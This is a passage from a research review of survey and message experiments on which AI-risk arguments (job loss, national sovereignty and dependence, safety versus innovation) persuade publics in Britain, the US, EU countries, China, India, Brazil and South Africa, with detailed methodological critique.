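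A respondent may want strict rules in a scenario where AI destroys jobs and still think that it won't happen. An argument about jobs also has to convince people of the danger, and an AI company can answer it by promising new jobs. Battiston and colleagues' balanced speech, which presented both the threat to old jobs and the promise of new ones, gives some idea of how well that answer works. The speech still raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, more than half the effect of the pessimistic speech.

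### Does strong labour protection weaken the argument?

One hypothesis is that warnings about AI taking jobs frighten people less where the law makes it hard to fire them or supports them well when they lose a job. Europe has stronger labour protections than the United States, so a campaigner who believed this would use the jobs argument in the United States and look for a different one in Germany.

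The evidence on existing worry is mixed. YouGov found that Spaniards were far more positive than Britons about AI's effect on job security so far, which fits the hypothesis because Spanish law protects employees more than British law does. But the University of Vienna reported that the belief that AI replaces workers was especially widespread in economically developed countries, many of which have strong protections. People in those countries may have worried more because AI was more common there.

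Battiston and colleagues' experiment directly tests whether the argument is more persuasive where employees are easier to dismiss. German and Italian employees are much harder to dismiss than American ones, so if the hypothesis is right, the pessimistic speech should have worked best in the United States. It raised demand for intervention by 6.3 points there and by an average of 6.75 points in the two European countries. The effect was smaller in Germany than in the United States, as the hypothesis predicts, but larger in Italy.

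The test is weak, though. The difference between the European average and the American effect has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the results are compatible with a European effect more than 4 points smaller than the American one, and just as compatible with a larger one. With only three countries, any national trait on which Italy and Germany are at opposite ends would explain the results better than labour law does.

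The hypothesis is hard to defend on the grounds that Italian law protects employees but not everyone else. In the Italian sample, 13.8% were self-employed and 7.4% unemployed, compared with 8.6% and 4.8% in the German one. The combined share of these groups was less than 8 percentage points higher in Italy, so the speech would have had to persuade practically all of the extra people to explain the 8.1-point gap between the countries.

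A more basic problem is that the hypothesis assumes people respond to the threat to their own job. The speeches didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs, and pensioners were among those most willing to sign a petition after hearing the warning. If people mainly worry about workers in general, their own contract should matter little. Strong job protections could even make the argument more persuasive, because people used to the state protecting workers may find a promise to protect them from AI more believable.

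Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey would allow a better test because it covers eleven countries that protect workers in different ways. In Denmark, employers can dismiss people fairly easily but unemployment benefits are generous, while Italian law has traditionally relied more on making dismissal difficult. If protection matters, demand for strict rules should rise less where workers are better protected when people consider a situation with only job losses instead of one that also has new jobs. The comparison would also show which kind of protection matters.

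Comparing people within one country would be even better, because Germans with permanent and temporary contracts have the same government, newspapers and language. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, a 2026 conference paper, describes experiments with 6,000 people in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, Germany and Italy. Labour protection should matter most to these people.

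Workers in western Europe may also be harder to frighten about job losses than campaigners expect. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of the region, argues that workers who are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects from it, so exposure is more likely to weaken their support for redistribution than to strengthen it. These workers might ignore a warning about jobs because they hope for a raise, regardless of how well the law protects them from dismissal.

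## Arguments about national sovereignty and foreign dependence

Warnings about foreign AI have to name different countries for different audiences, usually the United States in Europe and China in the United States. By contrast, a union can warn Americans and Germans about lost jobs in nearly the same words.

The warning also comes in two versions, one about dependence on foreign AI and one about a race that a rival country might win. Someone in Britain can resent relying on American software without caring whether China gets ahead.

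Either version can support building AI faster or regulating it harder.

| Claim | As a reason to build | As a reason to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | "We rent our AI from California, so we must make our own." | "Companies in California ignore our voters, so we must make them obey our laws." |
| Race | "China is right behind us, so we can't slow down." | "Nobody wins a race that ends in disaster, so we must agree on limits." |

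In eco's *Majority of the population supports the expansion of data centres in Germany*, the German internet industry warns that Germany will become more dependent on other regions unless it builds more data centres. The European Commission uses sovereignty to defend its rules. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that when Donald Trump attacked Europe's digital laws, a Commission spokesperson called regulating business on EU territory a "sovereign right".

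A campaigner for AI safety could therefore persuade many people that Britain depends too much on the United States, and the result could be a bigger British AI industry with no new safety laws. Rivalry between countries doesn't necessarily weaken support for rules, though. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, even though China and the United States are said to be racing each other to develop it.

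### Naming America or China to Britons

The best British evidence is a split-sample test in the December 2025 survey for *UK Compass*, described in the study's main report, Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*. A random third of the sample rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. Another third got the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest got it with "before China does".

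| Answer, % | Neutral | US named | China named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 25 | 34 | 32 |
| Very important | 28 | 29 | 23 |
| Extremely or very important | 53 | 63 | 55 |
| Not very important at all | 7 | 5 | 10 |

With about 925 people per version, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points under simple random sampling. The true margin is probably larger. Diffusion reports a margin of ±2.7 points for all 2,774 respondents, compared with ±1.9 for a simple random sample. Weighting the sample to match the population probably explains most of the difference. If weighting widens the margin by the same proportion for each third of the sample, the margin for comparing two versions is about 6.5 points.

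Naming the United States produced a clear 10-point rise, while the 2-point rise from naming China is well within the margin of error. The two effects differ by 8 points, so Britons responded more to the version that named the United States.

However, the China result depends on which answers are counted. The share who answered "extremely important" rose by 7 points when the question named China, almost as much as when it named the United States. Diffusion concludes that mentioning China polarises people, making those who already care feel more strongly and leading others to reject the idea. The rise in intensity is probably real, but the rise in rejection, from 7% to 10%, is small enough to be chance.

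Diffusion describes the question as identical apart from the competitor, but the two additions differ in more than the country named. The wording about America says that Britain will rely on someone else's AI if it doesn't develop its own. The wording about China sets a deadline, which is odd because China already has its own AI industry. Someone who knows this could be very worried about China and still see no point in Britain trying to get there first.

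The 8-point difference could come from the countries named, or from dependence being a more persuasive argument than a race. Testing two more versions, "rather than relying on technologies from China" and "before the United States does", would separate these explanations.

Britons seem to view AI companies less favourably when they are described as American. In the same survey, unfavourable views of "AI technology companies" exceeded favourable ones by 24 points, and the gap grew to 33 points for "US AI technology companies". Asked to choose between two statements, 69% said that relying on American technology makes Britain too dependent on foreign powers, and 15% said that it keeps the country competitive.

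They may dislike Silicon Valley or Donald Trump rather than foreignness itself, though. In Diffusion's focus groups, people talked about Silicon Valley more often than about America, and one woman said, "I don't think Mr. Trump shares my values". If many people feel as she does, the argument could lose force under another president, and it might never have worked if the companies were Canadian.

The answers also measure how much people want Britain to build AI, so the 10 points are not a gain in support for regulation. Diffusion also asked its six segments of the public about regulating AI, using neutral, American and Chinese versions of the question. Those answers are more relevant to a safety campaigner, but Diffusion's advice to "lead with American dependency" comes from the question about building AI.

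### Green and Reform voters

Diffusion also claims that naming the wrong country to a group of voters backfires. For example, it says that Green voters respond to mentions of the United States, while voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, respond to mentions of China. The table shows the share who called British AI extremely or very important, with group sizes estimated from each party's share of the sample.

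| Group | People per version | Neutral, % | US named, % | China named, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Green in 2024 | 55 | 39 | 59 | 31 |
| Would vote Green now | 150 | 37 | 57 | 34 |
| Voted Reform in 2024 | 120 | 50 | 64 | 70 |
| Would vote Reform now | 210 | 53 | 57 | 69 |

Diffusion highlights the 20-point rise among people who voted Green in 2024 as the largest effect of any wording on any group. With 55 people per version, the margin of error is about 19 points before weighting and perhaps 27 after, so this result is very weak evidence on its own.

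People who would vote Green now are a larger group than past Green voters, so their answers are better evidence. Naming the United States also raised their answers by 20 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 16 points after allowing for weighting. Naming China lowered answers by 8 points among past Green voters and 3 points among current ones, but both falls are well within the margin of error, so they are not good evidence of a backfire.

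Green supporters probably respond to mentions of America, and there is no good evidence that mentioning China puts them off. Reform supporters probably respond to mentions of China. The evidence for a difference between the parties is stronger than the evidence for most of the separate results. Among current supporters, the Chinese wording did 12 points better than the American one with Reform and 23 points worse with the Greens, a 35-point difference that is much larger than the margin of error of about 21 points.

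The results by segment are also a mix of solid and weak. Among Alarmed Populists, the share answering "extremely important" rose from 23% to 45% when the question named the United States, a rise too large to be chance. Among Hopeful Regulators, who use AI a lot and want strong rules, it rose from 34% to 49% when the question named China. Diffusion suggests they saw a reason to build robust institutions. But only about 120 Hopeful Regulators answered each version of the question, so the rise may be noise, and nobody asked them for their reasons.

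Diffusion reports no measurable backlash against the American wording in any segment or party, but a test with only 100 or 200 people per version could easily miss a 10-point fall.

### Does dependence beat extinction?

Diffusion says that messages about dependence on America outperform messages about existential risk in Britain, but it has not compared them in the same test. Its evidence for the dependence messages is a change in how many people call British AI important. Its evidence on existential risk is the low score of the long-term message in the dial test, where none of the five messages was mainly about dependence.

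Diffusion bases its explanation for the difference on its focus groups. A researcher traced 282 chains of reasoning in what 48 participants said, from concrete things such as ChatGPT or "our books and music" to the values they thought were at stake. The researcher also classified participants by whether they believed institutions could still act on AI. Thirteen did, nine did not, and 26 were mixed. Most of the talk about sovereignty came from participants who believed institutions could act, while those who did not accounted for most of the talk about machines outpacing people.

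*Diffusion* infers that campaigners should talk about sovereignty because it leads people to demand action, while fear of AI in general leads to resignation. The causation could easily run the other way. Someone who believes that governments can act may prefer to talk about problems governments know how to solve, and someone who has given up may talk about being overtaken by machines. An experiment would settle this by randomly assigning people to receive one message or the other, then asking both groups whether they think action is possible and whether they want it.

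### The California survey

Diffusion writes that its British results mirror those of a parallel study in the United States, with the countries swapped. That study must be its survey of California, because Diffusion says Britain is the first place where it has used the method on a whole national population, and the findings it attributes to the American study match the Californian ones.

Diffusion's *What Californians think about AI* reports an online survey of 1,400 adults in the state from 29 April to 8 May 2025. More respondents thought it was important for America to advance AI than did not, by a margin of 20 points. The margin was 35 points when the question included the words "before China does".

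Californians' 15-point rise is not directly comparable with the 2-point rise in Britain, because the British figure is a simple percentage and the Californian one is a net score. In a net score, one person who switches from "not important" to "important" counts twice. If the net score is the top two answers minus the bottom two, then in Britain naming China raised it by 1 point and naming the United States raised it by 15.

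On that reading, the American and British publics each responded to the rival that their own politicians complain about most, and by the same amount. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the effects of naming China in California and in Britain would be 14 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so it could be due to chance. The questions also differ, because advancing American AI would extend an existing lead, whereas Britain would be developing its AI from far behind.

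Californians were also more divided than the average shows. Among Alarmed Populists, net importance rose by 41 points when the question named China, from −39 to +2. Among Market Optimists, who are enthusiastic about AI and wary of government, it fell by 33 points, from +77 to +44. If each version went to a separate half of the sample, as is usual in split-sample tests, only about 130 Alarmed Populists and 100 Market Optimists saw each one. The shifts are probably too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is very uncertain.

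Diffusion suggests that Market Optimists took the mention of China as a sign of government overreach. British Market Optimists did not react the same way. Their answers fell by only 4 points when the question named China and 3 when it named the United States, which Diffusion attributes to sampling error. So the British test repeats the Californian result for populists but not for Market Optimists.

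TechEquity, the advocacy group that commissioned the survey, published *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). The report concludes that Californians do not think "winning the AI race" matters most and would not want lawmakers to put winning ahead of trustworthy AI. That may well be true, since people can care more about advancing AI when they hear about China and still care most about safety. But the report leaves out the China question, so it doesn't show that mentioning China made Californians keener to advance AI. Diffusion discusses this effect and warns that opponents of regulation can use it to present rules as a handicap.

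California is a poor stand-in for the United States on this question in particular. Many of the big AI companies are headquartered there, so Californians who want America to advance AI may be thinking of local jobs and tax revenue. The state also leans heavily Democratic. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents reacted worse to "Silicon Valley executives" than to "tech industry executives", which Diffusion attributes to Silicon Valley's reputation within the state.

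It is hard to guess whether a national survey would find a larger effect. The British results suggest it would, because mentioning China worked best with voters on the right, and California has relatively few of them. But Market Optimists, the group that reacted badly to the mention of China, were the only Californian segment that leaned Republican.

Evidence from California or any other American state cannot show how well arguments about dependence on foreign AI work abroad, because Americans rely mostly on American AI. Campaigners there can warn about an AI race but have little foreign dependence to point to.

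### Experiments in the European Union

In one part of *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) prompted some Germans to think about digital sovereignty and then measured support for building more data centres. The prompt raised support only marginally.

In a conjoint experiment on data centres, people strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's nationality had a large effect even compared with a substantial rise in electricity prices.

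Germans in this study apparently cared a lot about who owned a data centre, but reminding them of sovereignty did not make them want many more data centres. This counts against eco's argument. It may also mean that the British rise of 10 points overstates how persuasive the dependence argument is. Heering and Voeten kept the reminder separate from the question about building, while Diffusion mentioned America in the question itself, which could have changed what people thought they were answering.

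The conjoint result also has a limit. The features varied independently, so a European operator was no more likely than an American one to come with expensive electricity, and people could favour Europe without giving up anything. In practice, a European alternative may cost more or work less well.

König and Leidorf-Tidå, in *Who supports digital sovereignty regarding artificial intelligence?*, surveyed people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden, four countries with different attitudes to the United States and China. They asked whether people would support sovereignty in AI even if it meant promoting applications that were more expensive and performed worse.

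König and Leidorf-Tidå also examine whether accepting that bargain is related to enthusiasm for AI, support for state intervention, nationalism, attachment to Europe, and trust in the EU and in American and Chinese technology companies. Any of these could affect how persuasive people find the sovereignty argument. Because the study measures existing opinions, it can show that people who distrust American companies want European AI, but not that making people distrust those companies would make them want it.

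Heermann and Bien, in *Rally Around the Regulatory Polity?*, come closest to the comparison campaigners need. They ran survey experiments in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden in December 2025 and January 2026. In one, they told some participants that the Trump administration had demanded that Europe abandon its digital regulation, to see whether people would rally behind the rules or give them up for a better deal on tariffs.

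Another experiment reminded people of Europe's dependence on either the United States or China, then asked them to choose between packages of digital policies. Naming both countries in the same role avoids the problem with Diffusion's wording. Because the packages include both regulation and industrial policy, the experiment can distinguish people who want stricter rules from people who want European companies to catch up.

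Heermann and Bien expect worries about threats and dependence to increase support for more sovereign policies, and fear of retaliation from Washington or Beijing to reduce it. The balance between these effects could easily differ between countries. A Pole who thinks American troops keep Russia out has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than a Spaniard does.

Neither study's results are public yet, so a campaigner in Warsaw or Stockholm can use polls but has no published experiment on a sovereignty argument about AI.

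### Would Europeans replace American technology?

In March 2026, YouGov asked just over 1,000 people in each of the five largest EU countries whether European governments and businesses should replace American data storage, video conferencing and payment systems with European ones. About 62% called it a good idea, 13% a bad one, and 25% did not know. The table shows the figures for each country, from Scott's *Digital sovereignty*, alongside three other questions from the same winter and spring.

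| Country | Replacing US technology is a good idea, % (Scott) | EU digital rules matter more than good relations with the US, % (YouGov) | Europeans should only be able to choose EU providers, % (YouGov) | Time for Europe to go its own way, % (Bertelsmann Stiftung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 67 | 61 | 24 | 72 |
| Germany | 65 | 70 | 27 | 76 |
| Spain | 64 | 64 | 22 | 74 |
| France | 58 | 73 | 29 | 69 |
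| Poland | 49 | 60 | 21 | 63 |

Poland ranks last on every question. Scott attributes its lower support for replacing American technology to closer ties with the United States. But 38% of Poles answered "don't know", and only about 13% thought it was a bad idea, almost the same as the 12% in Germany. Among people with an opinion, roughly four in five Poles were in favour, compared with five in six Germans.

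Undecided Poles may still lean towards America. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026) reports answers to a more general question, whether Europe should go its own way after half a century of cooperation with the United States. With every answer counted as agreement or disagreement, 37% of Poles disagreed, more than in any other country listed. In Britain, 33% disagreed.

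A sovereignty argument might therefore have more potential to persuade people in Poland than in Germany, because more Poles are undecided. But more Poles also have a reason to resist it.

The wording of the question matters even more than the country. In the April edition of YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), only 21–29% wanted to limit Europeans to providers with headquarters in the EU, and majorities in all five countries preferred a free choice. People can support a switch by governments and businesses and still oppose restricting everyone else's choice. YouGov also told respondents in April to assume that every provider follows EU rules, which removes one of the main reasons to worry about foreign providers.

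In January, YouGov asked whether the EU should protect online safety and privacy even if this damaged its relationship with the United States. Between 60% and 73% said yes. This is the clearest sign that Europeans connect sovereignty with regulation, although the question was not about AI.

YouGov labelled the January results with the name of People vs Big Tech, a campaign against the power of large technology companies, and the April results with the name of BSA, a software industry group. Each group presumably paid for its questions, and each got answers that suit it from people in the same five countries within three months.

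Countries differ most when a question mentions cost. Trindade Pereira's *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* reports an EU Eurobarometer survey in which 76% of Danes said they would switch to an EU-based digital provider even if it cost more, compared with 45% of Czechs and Bulgarians and 35% of Estonians. A Swedish researcher quoted in the article thinks people in some eastern European countries see digital tools as a commodity rather than critical infrastructure. But Croatia doesn't fit an east–west divide, because 73% of Croatians said they would switch, the same as in Sweden.

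People may also overstate what they would do. In a German survey described by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, only 6% said they used European AI applications or chatbots. Some of the rest may not know of any, or may have tried one and preferred an American rival.

Polls could also exaggerate support for digital sovereignty, as they did for tariffs. *A game of tariffs* reports conjoint experiments in Germany and Britain in which people consistently preferred other economic policies to tariffs, even when the tariffs were presented as a response to the United States. Direct polls had suggested much more support. Poll questions about digital sovereignty could have a similar problem because they present a single attractive goal and leave out everything else a government could do with the money. Heering and Voeten's results suggest that the preference for European owners is more robust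 than support for tariffs, but people in their study didn't have to pay for European ownership.

Many Europeans also doubt that replacing American technology is possible. In YouGov's March poll, 41% called it unrealistic and 40% realistic. Germans were among the keenest on the idea but also the most pessimistic, with 51% calling it unrealistic, compared with 32% in both France and Poland. Germans' main doubt is probably whether switching is feasible, so a campaigner there might do better to show a hospital or city that has already switched than to explain again why dependence is dangerous.

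According to *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026), 86% of respondents in a European survey thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59% called this a real and concrete risk. In June 2026, after the survey, the Trump administration temporarily cut off foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Campaigners can now cite a real example, but it can't convince many more people that a cut-off could happen, because 86% already thought it likely. It might make people more willing to pay to avoid one.

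## Evidence from China, India, Brazil and South Africa

Much less evidence is available on which AI risk arguments persuade people in Brazil, India and South Africa than in the UK or Poland. The broadest source is the conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, which included at least 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Participants did not read arguments meant to persuade them, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about which arguments would be persuasive.

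### From one choice to a marginal mean

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Suppose a Brazilian sees these two proposals for policing:

- Proposal 1 aims at people's safety, comes from government authorities and applies nationally.
- Proposal 2 aims at innovation, comes from technology firms and applies nationally.

She picks the first proposal, so it scores 1 and the second scores 0. The 1 goes into the averages for safety, government and national rules, and the 0 goes into the averages for innovation, firms and national rules. Both proposals are for national rules, so her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer international ones.

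Her choice also can't show whether she cared about safety or about government. But the features varied independently. Across all 256,302 proposals, safety appeared with government about as often as with firms, so the influence of the other features averages out. A feature's marginal mean is the average score of all proposals that include it. It was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, which gives the 12-point preference for safety. The gaps between governments and firms, and between international and national rules, were only about 3 points each.

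The preference for safety was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). The other preferences varied more. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace, but preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. They preferred international rules by 5.0 points for warfare and by about 2 points for the workplace and policing.

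### The results by country

The table shows the percentage-point gap between marginal means in each country. A plus sign means people preferred the option named first, and "ns" marks gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column converts the safety gap into the share of people who chose a proposal aimed at safety over one aimed at innovation.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Chose safety when aims differed, % |
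|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 69 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 68 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (ns) | 65 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | +7.0 | 62 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 58 |
| India | +3.0 (ns) | +1.6 (ns) | +5.4 | 53 |
| China | +1.3 (ns) | +10.5 | −4.0 | 51 |

In Lundgren and Tallberg's appendix, the preferences for safety in India and China both fall just short of statistical significance. The estimate for India is larger than China's but less precise.

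China and the United States differ by 15.5 points in their preference for safety, with a standard error of about 1. The gap between South Africa and the United States is less than 3 points and could be due to chance. The four countries therefore don't form a single group that cares less about safety than Western publics do. The preference also doesn't simply follow worry about AI. In Pew's survey, Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans, but their preference for safety here is only a little over half as strong.

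Brazilians' slight preference for self-regulation by firms comes from their views on AI in the workplace and doesn't appear for policing or warfare. South Africans show the same pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see firms as the natural authority at work because firms run the AI there. This fits the pattern better than their other suggestion, that people turn to private bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology, because a weak state should be at least as much of a problem in policing as in the workplace.

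The United States and China lead in AI, and they are the only two countries in the experiment whose publics don't favour international rules. Americans have no clear preference, and the Chinese prefer national rules, especially for warfare. Perhaps people in leading countries think they have less to gain from shared rules, but the experiment didn't collect people's reasons.

### Which arguments might find an audience

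These preferences are only indirect evidence of which arguments would persuade people. They suggest that people in Britain, Germany and the United States, and probably South Africa, would be receptive to warnings about safety. People in China and India would likely be far less sympathetic to an argument for giving up innovation for the sake of safety. An argument that rules make AI reliable enough to be useful might do better there, because both publics lean towards regulation. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI needs regulating, the average was 5.59 in China and 4.77 in India.

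An evenly split public may also be easier to persuade, depending on why it is split. The 51% in China could mean that nearly everyone is indifferent, or that half the country firmly wants safety and half firmly wants innovation. An argument should work much better if people are indifferent. Each respondent made nine choices, so an analyst could check whether individuals consistently chose the same side.

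Chinese respondents may also choose innovation because they see little danger in AI. Across all country groups combined, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, and Chinese respondents were the most likely to see it as an opportunity. If that explains their answers, convincing them that AI is dangerous could substantially change what they want from regulation. The experiment on autonomous weapons by Rosendorf and colleagues offers some support, since information about risk affected Chinese participants much as it affected the others.

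In arguments about job loss, the proposed remedy could matter as much as the warning. Brazilians who worry about losing work to AI may respond better to a demand that companies change how they use it than to a demand for a new government agency. The preference is small, though, and one person could take "technology firms" to mean a local employer while another thinks of Google.

Using a misuse argument about police surveillance poses a different problem in China, where people preferred government rules more strongly than anywhere else. It would mean portraying the state as the wrongdoer while asking it to write the rules, which would be awkward in any country but probably most awkward in China.

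Indians, Brazilians and South Africans all preferred international rules for AI to national ones, even though they depend on foreign AI. The argument that "Rules for AI shouldn't be made in Washington and Beijing without us" may therefore appeal to them more than a call for their countries to protect their sovereignty by acting alone.

The experiment provides the least evidence on arguments about loss of control. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but none of the questions were about AI escaping control or causing extinction.

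### Message experiments with Chinese readers

In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of wording the argument that AI will take jobs. Their seven experiments had a total of 1,907 participants, recruited through the Chinese online platform Credamo. Most participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some then read a list of industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, sales and education. Others read the same list with a percentage beside each industry, and the percentages added up to 58.

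The percentages made the forecast less frightening in all seven experiments. In the sixth, people who saw them rated the threat from AI at 3.95 out of 7, compared with 4.59 for people who saw only the industries. They also supported AI research more, at 5.25 compared with 4.68. Wu and colleagues think that people average the small percentages instead of adding them up, and so judge mass unemployment to be less likely. In one experiment, the group with percentages read a slightly worse forecast, 59% instead of 58%, and still rated it as less likely.

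Another possible explanation is that some people may have found the forecast confusing and discounted it, if the Chinese original has the same flaw as the English translation. In the translation, 28% of the replaced jobs will come from services and 30% from everything else, which leaves 42% unaccounted for.

Either way, a Chinese campaigner who wants to raise concern about jobs should probably leave out the breakdown by industry. Listing industries without percentages did no better than the forecast alone. The experiments can't show how well the jobs argument works in China, because every participant read a forecast of job losses. But they show that a small change in wording can shift Chinese opinion on AI research by about half a standard deviation.

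Few studies have tested the same message in China and in a Western country. *The responsibility to inform* (Xu and Dong, 2026) did so with 270 Americans and 275 Chinese, although the message came from an AI company, not a critic. Participants read a blog post by an invented firm, BrightPathAI. One version was vague and promotional. The other described the training data, an independent ethics board and a way to appeal, admitted the product's limitations, and invited feedback.

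The open version made people more willing to use the company's AI in both countries, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 1.4 in China. Xu and Dong warn against comparing the two increases, because the American sample had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity while the Chinese one was a convenience sample. The Chinese participants were 14 years younger on average, and 93% had a degree, compared with 54% of the Americans. This matters to campaigners because a company they oppose can win people over in both countries with a message that admits some problems and promises oversight. The two versions differed in so many ways that it is unclear how much the admission contributed.

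*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that deals more directly with warnings. In it, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds, and reported their trust in AI before and after.

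This design can show whether Chinese readers respond differently to similar warnings from the government and from scientists. The published dataset contains the raw answers but no analysis. With about 53 people in each of the twelve groups, only large differences between groups would be detectable. Everyone read about a risk, so there is no comparison group to rule out that a fall in trust came partly from answering the same question twice.

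None of these three experiments included Indians, Brazilians or South Africans.

### Smaller surveys

*AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people in Germany and China weigh AI's risks and benefits differently. It surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, each of whom rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic. Their overall view of a statement depended about equally on its perceived risks and benefits, while the Germans' view depended about twice as much on benefits as on risks.

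If that holds more widely, a warning about risks might change Chinese opinions more than German ones, despite the Germans' reputation for caution. But the evidence is very thin. Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and family. On average, only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each statement. A retitled version, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), acknowledges that the researchers chose the two countries because participants there were easy for them to reach.

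Students at elite Chinese universities are another narrow group. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. They rated misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on the list, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, according to a fuller account of the *Survey*. (The foundation's summary gives 31%, which may count only those who agreed strongly.)

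These students apparently want regulation for reasons other than extinction, so an argument for regulation need not start with extinction. In the *Survey*, 61% also believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. This qualifies the Chinese preference for national rules in the conjoint experiment, because a person can want the Chinese government to write China's rules and also to reach an agreement with the United States.

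### Who is missing from online samples

Online panels in poorer countries overrepresent educated people. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample, 58% had, or expected to get, at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 41% in the American sample. Only about 107 of the 2,060 Indian respondents were in the lowest education group.

The survey's weights were meant to correct for this. In India they ranged from 0.28 to 17.36, so one respondent could count as much as 62 others. If the weights mostly correct for education, those 107 people make up around half of the Indian result. This makes the result so imprecise that its standard error is more than twice that of the Chinese estimate, as if only about 400 Indians had taken part. South Africa and Britain have the same problem.

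China's weights vary little, but this may only mean that the weighting corrected less, not that the sample was better. About 46% of the Chinese respondents had or expected a bachelor's degree, and no weight was below 0.75. These respondents therefore still make up more than a third of the weighted sample, far above their share of Chinese adults.

The quotas and weights didn't account for whether people lived in a city or a village. A city dweller with little schooling is a poor stand-in for a farm worker, even when her answers are counted seventeen times.

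The direction in which this skews the results is unclear. Across all countries, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs than among people with none of these, which suggests that the Indian and Chinese samples understate how much those publics want safety. However, India and China had by far the largest shares of high earners, so some of that difference may be between countries rather than classes. Dropping the weights gives educated Indians more influence, which should weaken the preference for safety if education is what matters, but the unweighted estimates were similar or slightly stronger.

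Inattention is a particular concern in India, where 53% failed the attention check, compared with 31% in China and 29% in South Africa. If everyone who failed had chosen at random, the preference among Indians who passed would be about 6 points instead of 3, still far below the American figure. Across all countries, people picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, which suggests that some weren't reading closely. This doesn't bias the comparisons, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

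### Candour under authoritarian rule

People in China may be reluctant to criticise the government in a survey, even an anonymous one. Among the conjoint results, this is most likely to affect the strong Chinese preference for government rules. That preference may partly reflect caution, since choosing technology firms over the authorities could feel like a political statement. The conjoint format makes this choice less revealing, because respondents could have picked the firms' proposal for its other features.

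China's first place in general support for regulation is also doubtful. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how Chinese respondents use rating scales. In China, agreeing that AI needs regulation also means agreeing with a government that already regulates it. Generous ratings have less effect on the choice between safety and innovation, because respondents had to pick one.

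Even honest answers may reflect what people have been allowed to hear. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that Chinese acceptance of AI should not be taken at face value because the country lacks an open information environment. This makes it harder to predict how Chinese people would respond to an argument, since a warning familiar to Americans may be new to them.

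Respondents' caution about sharing their views distorts message experiments less than ordinary polls, because it usually affects people who read an argument and people who didn't about equally. The exception is an argument that blames the government. Someone convinced by a warning about police surveillance has more reason to hide their opinion than someone who never read the warning, so the argument would look less persuasive than it is. This should be less of a problem for a warning about jobs, provided it blames companies.

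One way around this is a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The police use AI to watch people too closely". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, but no respondent has had to reveal their own answer to it. To test an argument, researchers would run the experiment both on people who had read it and on people who hadn't. That takes four groups instead of two, and the harmless statements add noise, so the sample would have to be several times larger than for a direct question.

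## Media, parties and trust as explanations of national differences

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the same warning about jobs raised demand for political intervention four times as much in Italy as in Germany. Many national traits could explain such a gap, including what parties say about AI, how newspapers cover it, which metaphors people use for it and whether they trust their government. Most research on these traits concerns baseline attitudes, so it can help explain why people in one country worry more than people in another, but rarely why an argument changes their views more.

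### Political parties

People often take their opinion of an unfamiliar issue from the party they already support. If left-wing parties treat AI as a threat, their voters should find warnings about lost jobs more convincing, while right-wing voters may dismiss them as left-wing propaganda.

In Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental European countries, progressive voters seem to be hostile to AI only in the two English-speaking countries. According to Dessewffy's article in Social Europe, up to 57% of progressive voters there see AI as harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly give positive or neutral answers. Dessewffy concludes that hostility to AI on the left is an Anglo-American phenomenon.

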